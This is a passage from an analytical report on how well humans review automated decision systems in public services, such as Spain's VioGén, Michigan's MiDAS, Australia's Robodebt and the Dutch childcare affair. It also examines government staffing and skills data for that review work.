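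Officers could raise the score if they thought the danger was greater. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same percentage, but this may well be the same measurement, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. This outside audit began in 2021, after the Spanish ministry had not taken up the offer of a free internal one. Eticas also writes on the AI Incident Database that officers raise the score even less often when they feel overworked.

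The tool's accuracy doesn't explain why officers so rarely changed the score. In a 2017 study, the team behind VioGén reported an area under the curve of 0.658 to 0.8. This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who isn't. The scores would therefore rank a fifth to a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

But officers can improve on a mediocre score only if they know something the score misses. In 2017 the Guardia Civil, one of the two main national forces, had 654 officers in specialised teams for women and children, fewer than one per police station. The following year, close to 30,000 police officers and other agents had access to VioGén. The 2004 law behind the system had called for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, but austerity after the 2008 financial crisis cut these teams sharply.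 An officer without that expertise may reasonably trust the formula over their own judgment. A low override rate can therefore also mean that conscientious reviewers lack the knowledge to correct a poor system.

Other officials then rely on the result. In 2018 a woman whom AlgorithmWatch calls Itziar P. reported threats from her husband, and the police rated the risk as low. She asked a judge to stop him seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because of the police rating, and seven months later the man killed both girls.

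A killing after a low score doesn't prove that an officer should have seen it coming, because low risk still means some risk. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) repeats the New York Times investigation's finding that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. Murder is far rarer, at about one in ten thousand women who report abuse, according to a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early stages. In March 2026, Madrid's regional government said that three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk, and called for a review of the system (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). That count is a good reason to reopen the files, but it can't provide an error rate because it leaves out the women with low scores who weren't attacked.

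The 95% figure describes how officers used a tool that Spain has since changed several times. In 2019 the tool's designers added a second calculation, specifically for lethal violence, that could automatically raise the risk level, which officers had seldom done by hand. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled under this version. The police moved to a new system, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and a new protocol for it took effect in July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). The new model drops the lowest risk level, according to *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* (El Periódico de Ceuta).

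In Catalonia, the prison service uses RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend or behave dangerously in other ways. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a report by legal scholars and statisticians, describes a short screening version and a complete one, with a dedicated team to support the staff who apply them. The Catalan government commissioned an external audit, published in early 2024, which led to proposals to add AI to the tool. An override rate for RisCanvi would need to be interpreted as cautiously as VioGén's, because it is also hard to define when a RisCanvi score is wrong. If a prisoner with a high score never reoffends, the score may still have been a sound estimate of the risk.

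Martínez Garay's team also argues that neither VioGén nor RisCanvi meets the AI Act's definition of AI, because neither adapts after deployment. This reading is open to doubt, since under the Act's definition an AI system only "may" adapt. If the team is right, the Act's duty to appoint competent and trained reviewers would not cover either tool, although both affect people's safety or liberty whether or not they adapt.

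### Where staff do depart from the score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a family. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied these cases in 2020 and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

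The researchers could later tell which scores had been wrong, so the fault worked much like a set of test cases with planted errors. This makes the study more informative than an override rate alone. It shows that experienced staff in a real public service can distinguish some bad scores from good ones, though not that they caught every bad score. A fault in the inputs may also be easier to notice than a bias that affects every score.

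American judges also depart from risk scores, with less encouraging results. Kentucky has required courts to consider a pretrial risk score since 2011, and the law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson found that judges often overrode this default, and that an initial rise in releases faded as they returned to their previous habits. Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

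Judges have the authority that the Polish counsellors lacked in practice, but authority doesn't guarantee that their overrides are correct. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants do. Where that is true, a judge who overrides the score will often make the decision worse. Judges also have an incentive to detain, because the public may criticize them for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but few people will notice when they jail a defendant who would have been harmless.

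It is hard to measure how many of these overrides were right. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody can check whether that person would have come back to court if released. VioGén has a similar problem. When an officer raises a woman's score, she gets more protection, and if that protection prevents an attack, the correct override looks like a false alarm. An office could therefore record every override perfectly and still be unable to fill in the bottom row of the table.

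### Do working conditions explain the difference?

The most plausible difference between these services is what reviewers know apart from the score. In Allegheny County, staff hear the caller's account and can look up the family's history, so they can compare the score with evidence it may not reflect, and judges hear from lawyers. The Polish counsellor had a few minutes with the person and spent most of them entering the answers that produced the score. A Spanish officer without specialist training was in a similar position. Reviewers who know little beyond the system's own inputs may notice an absurd result, but they have trouble finding an ordinary mistake.

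Reviewers' authority to override the AI also matters, but making overrides easier may not help much if reviewers have no time to form their own view. Polish counsellors only had to type a justification to change a profile, yet they rarely changed one, while Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval and still resisted wrong scores. But some counsellors knowingly let a wrong result stand, and for them the fear of a recorded disagreement could have been decisive.

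None of these findings establishes a cause. The services differ in their staff, their tools and the harm that a mistake can do, and nobody assigned working conditions to them at random. Eticas's finding about overworked officers is better evidence because it compares people within one service, but it relies on how overworked officers felt. Those who felt overworked may also work in places with different cases.

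Poland comes closest to a comparison over time. After the first months, the ministry added the ready-made justifications, and counsellors gained experience. The offices also gradually became less busy, with the average number of clients per employee falling from 95 in 2014 to 48 in 2022, according to the OECD's *Capacity assessment of the public employment services*. Any of these changes could have made overrides more common, but the evidence can't separate their effects, because the early figure counts recorded changes and the 2019 survey relies on what counsellors said they did. The ministry could have tested the justifications by giving them to a random half of the offices a few months before the rest.

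## What happened in public systems whose human checks failed?

The Polish counsellors met the people they sorted, but in Michigan between 2013 and 2015, a computer system could accuse someone of benefit fraud, fine them and take their tax refund before anyone had read the file. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to about half a million people. Courts and official inquiries have examined both systems in detail, so we know which human checks existed and why they failed.

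Neither system used machine learning. A federal judge called Michigan's "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Australia's mostly spread people's annual pay evenly over the year. They are still relevant because reviewers need time, information and authority however the software works. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a committee report, notes that older automated systems and AI raise many of the same concerns about error, transparency and accountability. These two systems should have been easy to supervise, since anyone could redo the arithmetic by hand.

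But a fixed rule makes the same mistake in every similar case, while a learned model's mistakes may be scattered and harder to predict. The two failures are therefore better evidence about whether institutions act on warnings than about whether a reviewer will notice one odd result.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared unemployment claims with employers' records. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* in December 2020 that MiDAS sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when the person also said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS could not judge intent, which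 separates fraud from error.

The agency also spread wages evenly over time. One woman's notice listed $733.45 in wages for every week from early April to late June 2014. Under this method, someone who lost a job in May could appear to have worked through June while claiming benefits. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and could later intercept their tax refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages.

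Federal rules required a public employee to establish the facts and decide. CSG, a consulting company advising the agency, recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions to an examiner, though an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. In the same advice, CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. Despite the federal rules and CSG's recommendation, the agency let MiDAS decide many cases alone. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that the state's technology department described the $47 million system as designed to work without human intervention.

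Employees handled some cases, but they lacked the authority to reach a different answer. They applied the same decision rules as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a fraud finding whether a person or the software processed it. In one woman's file, employees' names appear beside every step but one. A notice sent to her old address came back undelivered, and she later gave the agency her new address by phone. Nobody sent the questionnaire again, and the agency issued another fraud finding against her. She won a late appeal in 2017.

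The agency was also short of time. According to Government Technology, CSG reported in September 2014 that cases left over from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload, and that the backlog would continue.

Much of the early warning came from inside the agency. According to a later opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawyer in charge of the agency's policy unit testified to having recommended against the fraud rules, without success. Staff eventually told the agency's director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015. The next month, the US Department of Labor warned her that an automated system could not make these decisions. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

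The people accused of fraud were harmed first, and some went bankrupt. Michigan's unemployment agency later said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants sued in 2015, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not rule that they could seek damages until July 2022 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022). The state then settled for $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). The Court of Claims gave final approval more than eight years after the suit began (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

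### Did human involvement reduce MiDAS's errors?

Michigan reviewed its old unemployment fraud findings in stages and separated those made by computer alone from those involving staff. The best-known figure, that 93% were wrong, comes from a partial review of automatic findings in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying counts. The second row of the table comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The last two rows come from the final count in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

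| Review | Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim, May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The fairest comparison is between 85% and 44%, since both come from the same completed review. But the two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate. The agency didn't explain in its announcement how cases were referred to investigators. If investigators mostly received cases with stronger evidence, fewer of their findings would have been wrong even if they had approved everything.

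A rough calculation suggests that something like this happened. Suppose 85% of the cases referred to investigators were also false alarms. For only 44% of the remaining fraud findings to be wrong, investigators would have had to clear about 86% of the people wrongly flagged. They would have dismissed about 62,000 cases to leave the 22,589 in the table, assuming they never cleared anyone who had committed fraud. Such accurate screening is hard to reconcile with the court's description of employees applying the same rules as the software. Investigators may well have prevented some false findings, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

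The groups also overlapped, since in some files an employee opened the case and MiDAS did the rest. One woman's cases went from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., under the label the system used for automatic steps. The agency's witness still testified that an examiner had made the findings.

In most reversals in the final review, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The percentages measure the share of fraud accusations the agency couldn't support, not the share of people it had overpaid.

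In the interim review, 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement came from averaging wages over a quarter. These reversals made up about 34 of every 100 such cases reviewed, and reversals for all other reasons made up another 13. Averaging was agency policy, so an examiner could have avoided most of these errors only by refusing to follow it. More time per file would not have helped much unless the examiner was also allowed to ask the employer for weekly figures and wait for the answer.

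### Australia's Robodebt

Australia bases benefits on what people earn each fortnight, but employers used to report to the tax office only a total for a longer period, often a full year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared these totals with what people had declared. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, records about 300,000 discrepancies a year from this comparison. DHS had the resources to check only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, so its coverage ratio was about 0.07.

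Those 20,000 checks were fairly thorough. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, DHS dropped most of this work so that it could pursue every discrepancy. It asked people to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the period and treated the result as their income.

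Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, that is $500 a fortnight. The system could then treat this person as having hidden $500 of income in every fortnight out of work, and issue a demand for some of the benefits back.

DHS planned about 783,000 of these interventions in 2016–17, 39 times its usual number of manual checks. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces long extracts from the inquiry's report, explains that the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. DHS left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would respond online.

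The main check that nominally remained was the recipient's chance to correct the figures. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Some had moved house, and others couldn't get payslips from employers that had closed years earlier. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023).

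The failure came from wrong instructions as well as a shortage of reviewers. Before the online system was ready, officers applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, so a person was involved in every case. The shortage may also have mattered less than the government believed. The government had assumed that the hundreds of thousands of unchecked discrepancies were all debts, but the Royal Commission thought the old reviews of the riskiest cases had probably recovered most of the money at stake.

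DHS also had a legal warning before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month left out averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that a DHS official had intentionally misled DSS colleagues while the proposal was being prepared.

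Complaints and press reports made the errors public in December 2016 and January 2017, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation. DSS supplied new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 document and falsely explained that DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the data. The original plan had also let people do that. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

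Glenn's report accepted that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". That qualification matters because the problem was that DHS lacked the fortnightly figures and had stopped asking employers for them. The scheme continued until November 2019, two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law.

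A later report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, found that the share of debts reduced or cancelled after people contacted DHS had fallen from about 16% to 8%. The fall may not reflect an improvement, because the figures leave out everyone who never made contact, the people most likely to have a debt based on averaging.

According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, 526,000 people received debt notices. Some borrowed or drew on their retirement savings to pay. Many also faced a 10% penalty for supposedly failing to report income. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on income averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated and cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution because key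 admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and non-Dutch nationality was one of the indicators. Officials were supposed to check the applications with high scores, so the system had a human in the loop in the ordinary sense. Reportedly, nobody told them why a score was high. If so, they mainly lacked information, and a reviewer who sees only that a family is "high risk" may look for reasons to confirm it.

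The authority also applied harsh rules, demanding large repayments over small paperwork mistakes. As in Michigan, a reviewer who understood the score perfectly could still have done harm by following the rules. Parents, a lawyer who represented some of them, journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair. Tens of thousands of families had suffered, many falling into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

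### Did the people doing the checking take the blame?

Madeleine Elish developed the idea of the "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, from accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Attention there fell on the operators' mistakes, although the operators had only limited control over what the machines did and what information reached them.

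In the Michigan lawsuit, the two companies that helped create MiDAS tried to shift blame to human examiners. They argued that examiners had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases, so the software hadn't caused the harm. The court rejected this argument because the agency's rules had compelled the results, whoever applied them. The claimants also sued several managers, including the head of benefit overpayment collection, who had no part in deciding who had committed fraud and no power to stop collection. The court dismissed the claims against her and two other managers in 2021.

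More senior officials also escaped liability. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published by FindLaw), appeal judges held in 2023 that the agency's former director and the head of its policy unit were immune from the remaining claims, because the notices and appeals offered to these four claimants had not broken any clearly established law.

Robodebt doesn't fit Elish's pattern well, since the official inquiries concentrated on ministers, senior officials and lawyers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) treated frontline staff mainly as people managers should have listened to, and recommended better ways for them to report problems. But Robodebt and MiDAS are weak tests of Elish's pattern, because they had removed most of the reviewers who might have been blamed.

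The recipients were in the position most similar to that of the operators in Elish's concept. They had to check a calculation without the information behind it, and the system treated their silence as proof of a debt or of fraud. Applying the concept to recipients stretches it, but it describes who was harmed by the missing check. The original worry about operators is still realistic where professionals remain in the loop. One doctor told the Australian committee that doctors need legal protection from being held accountable for machines whose algorithms they don't fully understand.

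### Do oversight rules make faulty systems look acceptable?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight are harmful as well as ineffective. Because people can't reliably perform the oversight, the rules create a false sense of security, and governments adopt systems they would otherwise have to justify. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the human operator.

MiDAS and Robodebt don't directly support this, because neither won approval on the promise that an official would review every case. In Michigan the problem, at least at first, was too little human oversight. An oversight rule already existed, but the agency didn't follow it. Had federal officials enforced the rule from the start, MiDAS could not have issued fraud findings by itself overnight.

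Still, both cases show something like the effect Green describes. DSS answered the Ombudsman's legal doubts partly by pointing out that people could correct the data. So a human check that most recipients never used helped defend an unlawful calculation, which continued for another two and a half years. The companies in Michigan used the examiners' names in the files for a similar purpose.

Green's objection also applies to Michigan's remedy, a ban on fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. An agency could comply by sending every flag to an investigator, but roughly that arrangement produced the findings that failed review 44% of the time. This history has come up again with MiCARA, the software Michigan uses to check food-aid applications. In Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), an expert named Gilman warns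 that reviewers must understand such a system's limits to avoid deferring to it too much.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before using a system, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human review works, and obtain approval after public scrutiny. Under this process, outside lawyers could have spotted the problem with averaging, Robodebt's main defect, years earlier. But the process depends on an honest description of the system, and officials who kept averaging out of a Cabinet submission might have kept it out of a public one too.

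The strongest reply to Green is that human review has sometimes reduced error, as it did when staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty risk scores and in Australia's old manual process. Glenn reports that about 20% of people contacted turned out to have no debt, both before and after automation. Under the old process, an officer looked into the discrepancy before DHS demanded any money. Under Robodebt, someone who owed nothing could still receive a bill if they never saw the letter.

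Michigan's own review of its fraud findings may be the best evidence for this reply. Staff reviewed 62,784 cases and reversed about 44,000. They worked for the agency that had made the accusations, but they now had instructions to ask whether the person had been overpaid and had meant to commit fraud, and they could no longer rely on averaged wages. The agency could find its errors once it gave reviewers a better rule and the authority to apply it.

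But the work wasn't finished until two years after the agency switched off automatic findings. A later state audit, described by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found about 800,000 fraud investigations still open in December 2022, after claims surged during the pandemic. In nearly 80% of them, the agency had not made the related payments.

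## Do public bodies have the staff, skills and authority that review needs?

Staff at Michigan's unemployment agency corrected tens of thousands of wrong fraud findings once they had a better rule and the authority to apply it. It is hard to tell how many other public bodies could do the same, because audits and inventories in the United States, Britain and the EU deal mainly with AI specialists and paperwork. They show a shortage of technical skills but contain little information about the people who check AI outputs or how long those people have to check each one.

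A public body needs both specialists and reviewers, and may have plenty of one and hardly any of the other.

### Fewer staff, more systems

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses AI to help choose which taxpayers to audit and to answer taxpayers' questions. Its workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. If the workload stayed the same and the cuts fell evenly, reviewers would have had a quarter less time for each case. But the cuts may have been uneven, and many of the people who left probably never checked an AI output.

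The losses among technical staff are better documented. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that, according to the IRS's chief information officer, the agency had lost about 40% of its IT staff and 80% of its executives in a year. Three-quarters of the AI governance team also left, according to Briefly's extract of that article. That loss may matter more than the others, because a governance team is the natural group to look for errors that recur across many cases.

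The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO concluded that the cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools, and that the agency had no workforce plan to identify missing skills. By GAO's count, the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The two units most involved spent more than $58 million on AI that fiscal year, so the agency was paying for AI while losing the people who understood it. But GAO's conclusion concerns the staff who build and support these systems, and doesn't show whether the officers who audit the selected taxpayers question the selection.

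Automation can also add to reviewers' work. AUTO-WELF, a three-year research project, observed how public bodies in eight European countries automate welfare and held workshops with caseworkers and affected people. The project's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* describes caseworkers who had more tasks and more stress after the new systems arrived. Many also felt that they were losing knowledge of their own field, which they would need to spot a wrong output. The project gives no hours or caseloads, so its findings can't be used to calculate a coverage ratio.

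Where AI does save time, managers decide how to use it. The probation service in England and Wales has given its officers a tool called Justice Transcribe, which transcribes their meetings. According to the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, this gives them more time to protect the public and rehabilitate offenders. But someone still has to check the transcript. If a tool saves 30 minutes of typing and a proper check takes 10, the officer gains 20 minutes. A service that assigns all 30 minutes to other work leaves no time for the check.

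### Who has the expertise?

In a survey by Britain's National Audit Office, 70% of the government bodies that replied said difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier to using AI. About half of the posts advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. Both figures appear in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending. The survey predates March 2024, when government bodies used little AI and most were still piloting or planning it, so their answers describe the difficulty of starting to use AI more than that of supervising a system in daily use.

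The government's main response is to hire and train more specialists. Emran Mian, the most senior official in the science and technology department, wrote to the committee in July 2026 that digital, data and cyber staff make up about 5% of the civil service and should reach 10% by 2030. Mian (2026) concedes that the government has no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills. Its measures of progress will include recruitment, retention and completed training programmes.

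Doubling the number of specialists wouldn't necessarily add any reviewers. Most officials who deal with the public belong to a different profession, operational delivery, which has 290,000 members, over half of the civil service, according to WiredGov's *Upskill civil servants so they can effectively use artificial intelligence* (2025). They outnumber digital specialists by roughly ten to one. If the civil service stayed the same size and cut operational posts to make room for specialists, the government could meet its target but leave each remaining reviewer with more cases to check. The Public Accounts Committee has also asked for more support for frontline staff, and Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025) summarises its view that patchy expertise has made adoption uneven.

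American job advertisements point to a similar shortage. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Brookings think tank, counted more than 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016, of which about 1,600 mentioned AI. The annual number listing AI skills rose to 318 in 2024. From the start of 2025 to the study's publication in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise. Advertisements are an imperfect measure because some lead to no hire and some jobs that involve AI don't mention it. They also leave out departures, and many recently hired specialists were still on probation, when agencies can dismiss people more easily.

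The closest evidence on reviewers' own expertise comes from 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, conducted for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The interviews covered AI systems used in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most concentrated on data protection, technical problems, or legal and business risks.

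Eight of the interviewees worked for providers or deployers in public benefits. Five raised bias and five raised privacy. None mentioned the right to social security, though one referred to a possible loss of income. An office that hasn't recognised wrongful refusal of benefits as a risk of its software is unlikely to tell reviewers to look for it.

Thirty-eight interviews can't show how common these gaps are across Europe. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, long before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. Many interviewees were waiting for guidance, and deployers may have improved since then. Interviewees' heavy reliance on human oversight to control risks is the more lasting concern. For most of the safeguards they described, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights could not establish why the organisation had chosen them, how well they worked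 or whether anyone had tested them.

### What American agencies report about training

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office, requires most US federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which covers the training of people who operate the systems. In the 2025 edition, 41 agencies listed 3,611 uses and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact uses. Examples in Government Executive (2026) include software that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres. These need very different kinds of review.

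For each high-impact use, agencies are supposed to state which safeguards are in place. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the official file, gives these counts for the four safeguards most relevant to review:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
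| Human failsafe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

AI Analytics stresses that a blank doesn't mean "no". The share of high-impact systems for which agencies have established training could be anywhere from 10%, if every blank means untrained staff, to 82%, if every blank means a finished training programme. Among the systems with an answer it is 35%, but this could be too high for the rest, because agencies that had finished the work had more reason to report it.

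The number of blanks is almost identical in every row, which suggests that agencies skipped the whole set of questions for about 317 systems, not just the awkward ones. Some answers may be blank because many of the listed systems aren't in use yet. But Brookings looked only at high-impact systems already in use and found that more than 85% lacked at least some of the required information. That test is stricter, since a single missing item counts, but it rules out unfinished projects as the main explanation.

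The inventory has other limits. It counts a system that affects fifty people a year the same as one that affects a million. Agencies decide what their training contains, so an hour-long video could presumably count as established training. The 445 systems exclude another 110 that belong to categories presumed to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. The inventory also leaves out the state offices that process food aid, where much of the case-by-case review happens. The quality of the entries is an old problem, too. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

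These agencies will probably have to do more supervision. AI Analytics counts 1,040 systems in use and 1,919 in pilots or earlier stages. Some of the 1,919 will fail, but if all of them went live, agencies would have almost three times as many systems to supervise. Most of the growth is in large agencies. Eleven agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees together reported 60 uses, only 2% of the total, so the shortage isn't mainly a problem of small agencies taking on too much.

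### Does the reviewer get to see the error data?

A reviewer can save a great deal of time by knowing where a system tends to go wrong, but the provider may be the only one with that information. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of deployed federal systems whose inventory entries include who built them. Most entries in the full inventory don't include this information.

An agency's access to a contractor's error data depends on the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and other agreements signed between 2018 and 2025. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, so one office could negotiate good terms on data rights or testing without other offices learning about them. All four agreed to change this. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, not to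 represent federal contracts as a whole, and its finding doesn't mean the contracts lacked such terms.

GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*, which summarises the same audit, reports that agencies with too few data scientists and software engineers had trouble setting performance measures and evaluating vendors. An agency that can't define an acceptable error rate before it buys a system will find it hard to demand error data afterwards. In some cases, vendors introduced AI that agencies hadn't asked for.

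Providers can lack information as well. A provider of an asylum system told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that its developers couldn't check whether certain details in applications were proxies for characteristics such as ethnicity, because they had no access to the necessary data. The deployer has the cases but may not know how the provider built the model. Withholding the cases from the provider protects applicants' privacy, but both sides may then miss a pattern of errors unless they agree on a safe way to share information.

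A department that can't easily change supplier has less power to insist on that. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) warns that Britain's public sector depends on a small number of large technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir. It does so despite employing nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals, so headcount alone doesn't give a deployer control over its systems.

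Reviewers also need the person's records, which old computer systems can make slow to find. In March 2025, 21 of the 72 highest-risk outdated systems in British government still had no funding for repairs, according to the Public Accounts Committee. An officer who has to log in to three databases to check one payslip has less time to review the case.

### Authority on paper and in the office

There is less evidence on authority than on skills. Some people interviewed by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights said that staff could decline to use a system they thought unreliable. Others said they made it clear that staff bore the final responsibility. Telling reviewers they are responsible mostly exposes them to blame if they don't also have some power, such as permission to set the system aside. The interviews don't show how many deployers stress responsibility without giving that permission.

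The American inventory lists 37 systems with an established "human failsafe", which is the nearest thing to a count of systems whose reviewers have the authority they need. But a failsafe might be a switch that only a manager may use, which would do little for an officer who disagrees with one recommendation.

Caseworkers don't always feel powerless. Aisling Tuite, a researcher at South East Technological University in Ireland, reports on a Slovenian pilot of tools that help people search for work. The 14 caseworkers and counsellors who took part liked the technology, but felt strongly that they should control who got access to the information. Tuite criticises this attitude in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight* because it keeps power with officials and away from unemployed people, who wanted more direct access. The attitude suggests that these caseworkers would not simply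 defer to the software, but it was easy for them to be confident in a pilot that they liked and that involved no sanctions.

The way an office measures performance can discourage officers from using their authority to override recommendations. If a supervisor counts finished files, each override makes the officer look slow. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, asks whether agencies are measuring speed and productivity while ignoring a gradual loss of vigilance. In Spatola's own research, people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. This makes the worry plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and has no figures on how many agencies reward speed.

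### A court and a clinic with few staff

None of these figures apply to a court in India or a clinic in Kenya. The number of vacant data science posts in London doesn't show how many minutes a rural health worker has for each patient. National ratios of judges or doctors to population would be a better start, but they average quiet posts with overloaded ones and don't show how much time is left after hearings or ward rounds. Review capacity can still be calculated the same way everywhere. The following two settings and their numbers are invented to show what a court service or health ministry would have to find out.

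Suppose a trial judge has 1,000 hours a year to prepare decisions, each decision takes an hour to write, and 2,000 new cases a year need a decision. The court gets software that drafts decisions, and a rule requires a judge to review each draft.

| How the judge works | Minutes per decision | Decisions per year | Change in backlog per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes every decision | 60 | 1,000 | Grows by 1,000 |
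| Checks the AI draft against the case file | 40 | 1,500 | Grows by 500 |
| Reads only the AI draft | 10 | Up to 6,000 | Shrinks by up to 4,000 |

A proper check takes 40 minutes, so the coverage ratio is 0.75. The court would need four judges for every three it has now to stop the backlog growing. If 10,000 cases are already waiting, judges could clear them in two and a half years by reading only the drafts, and they would still formally have reviewed each one. A court president who has promised to end the delays will find that hard to resist.

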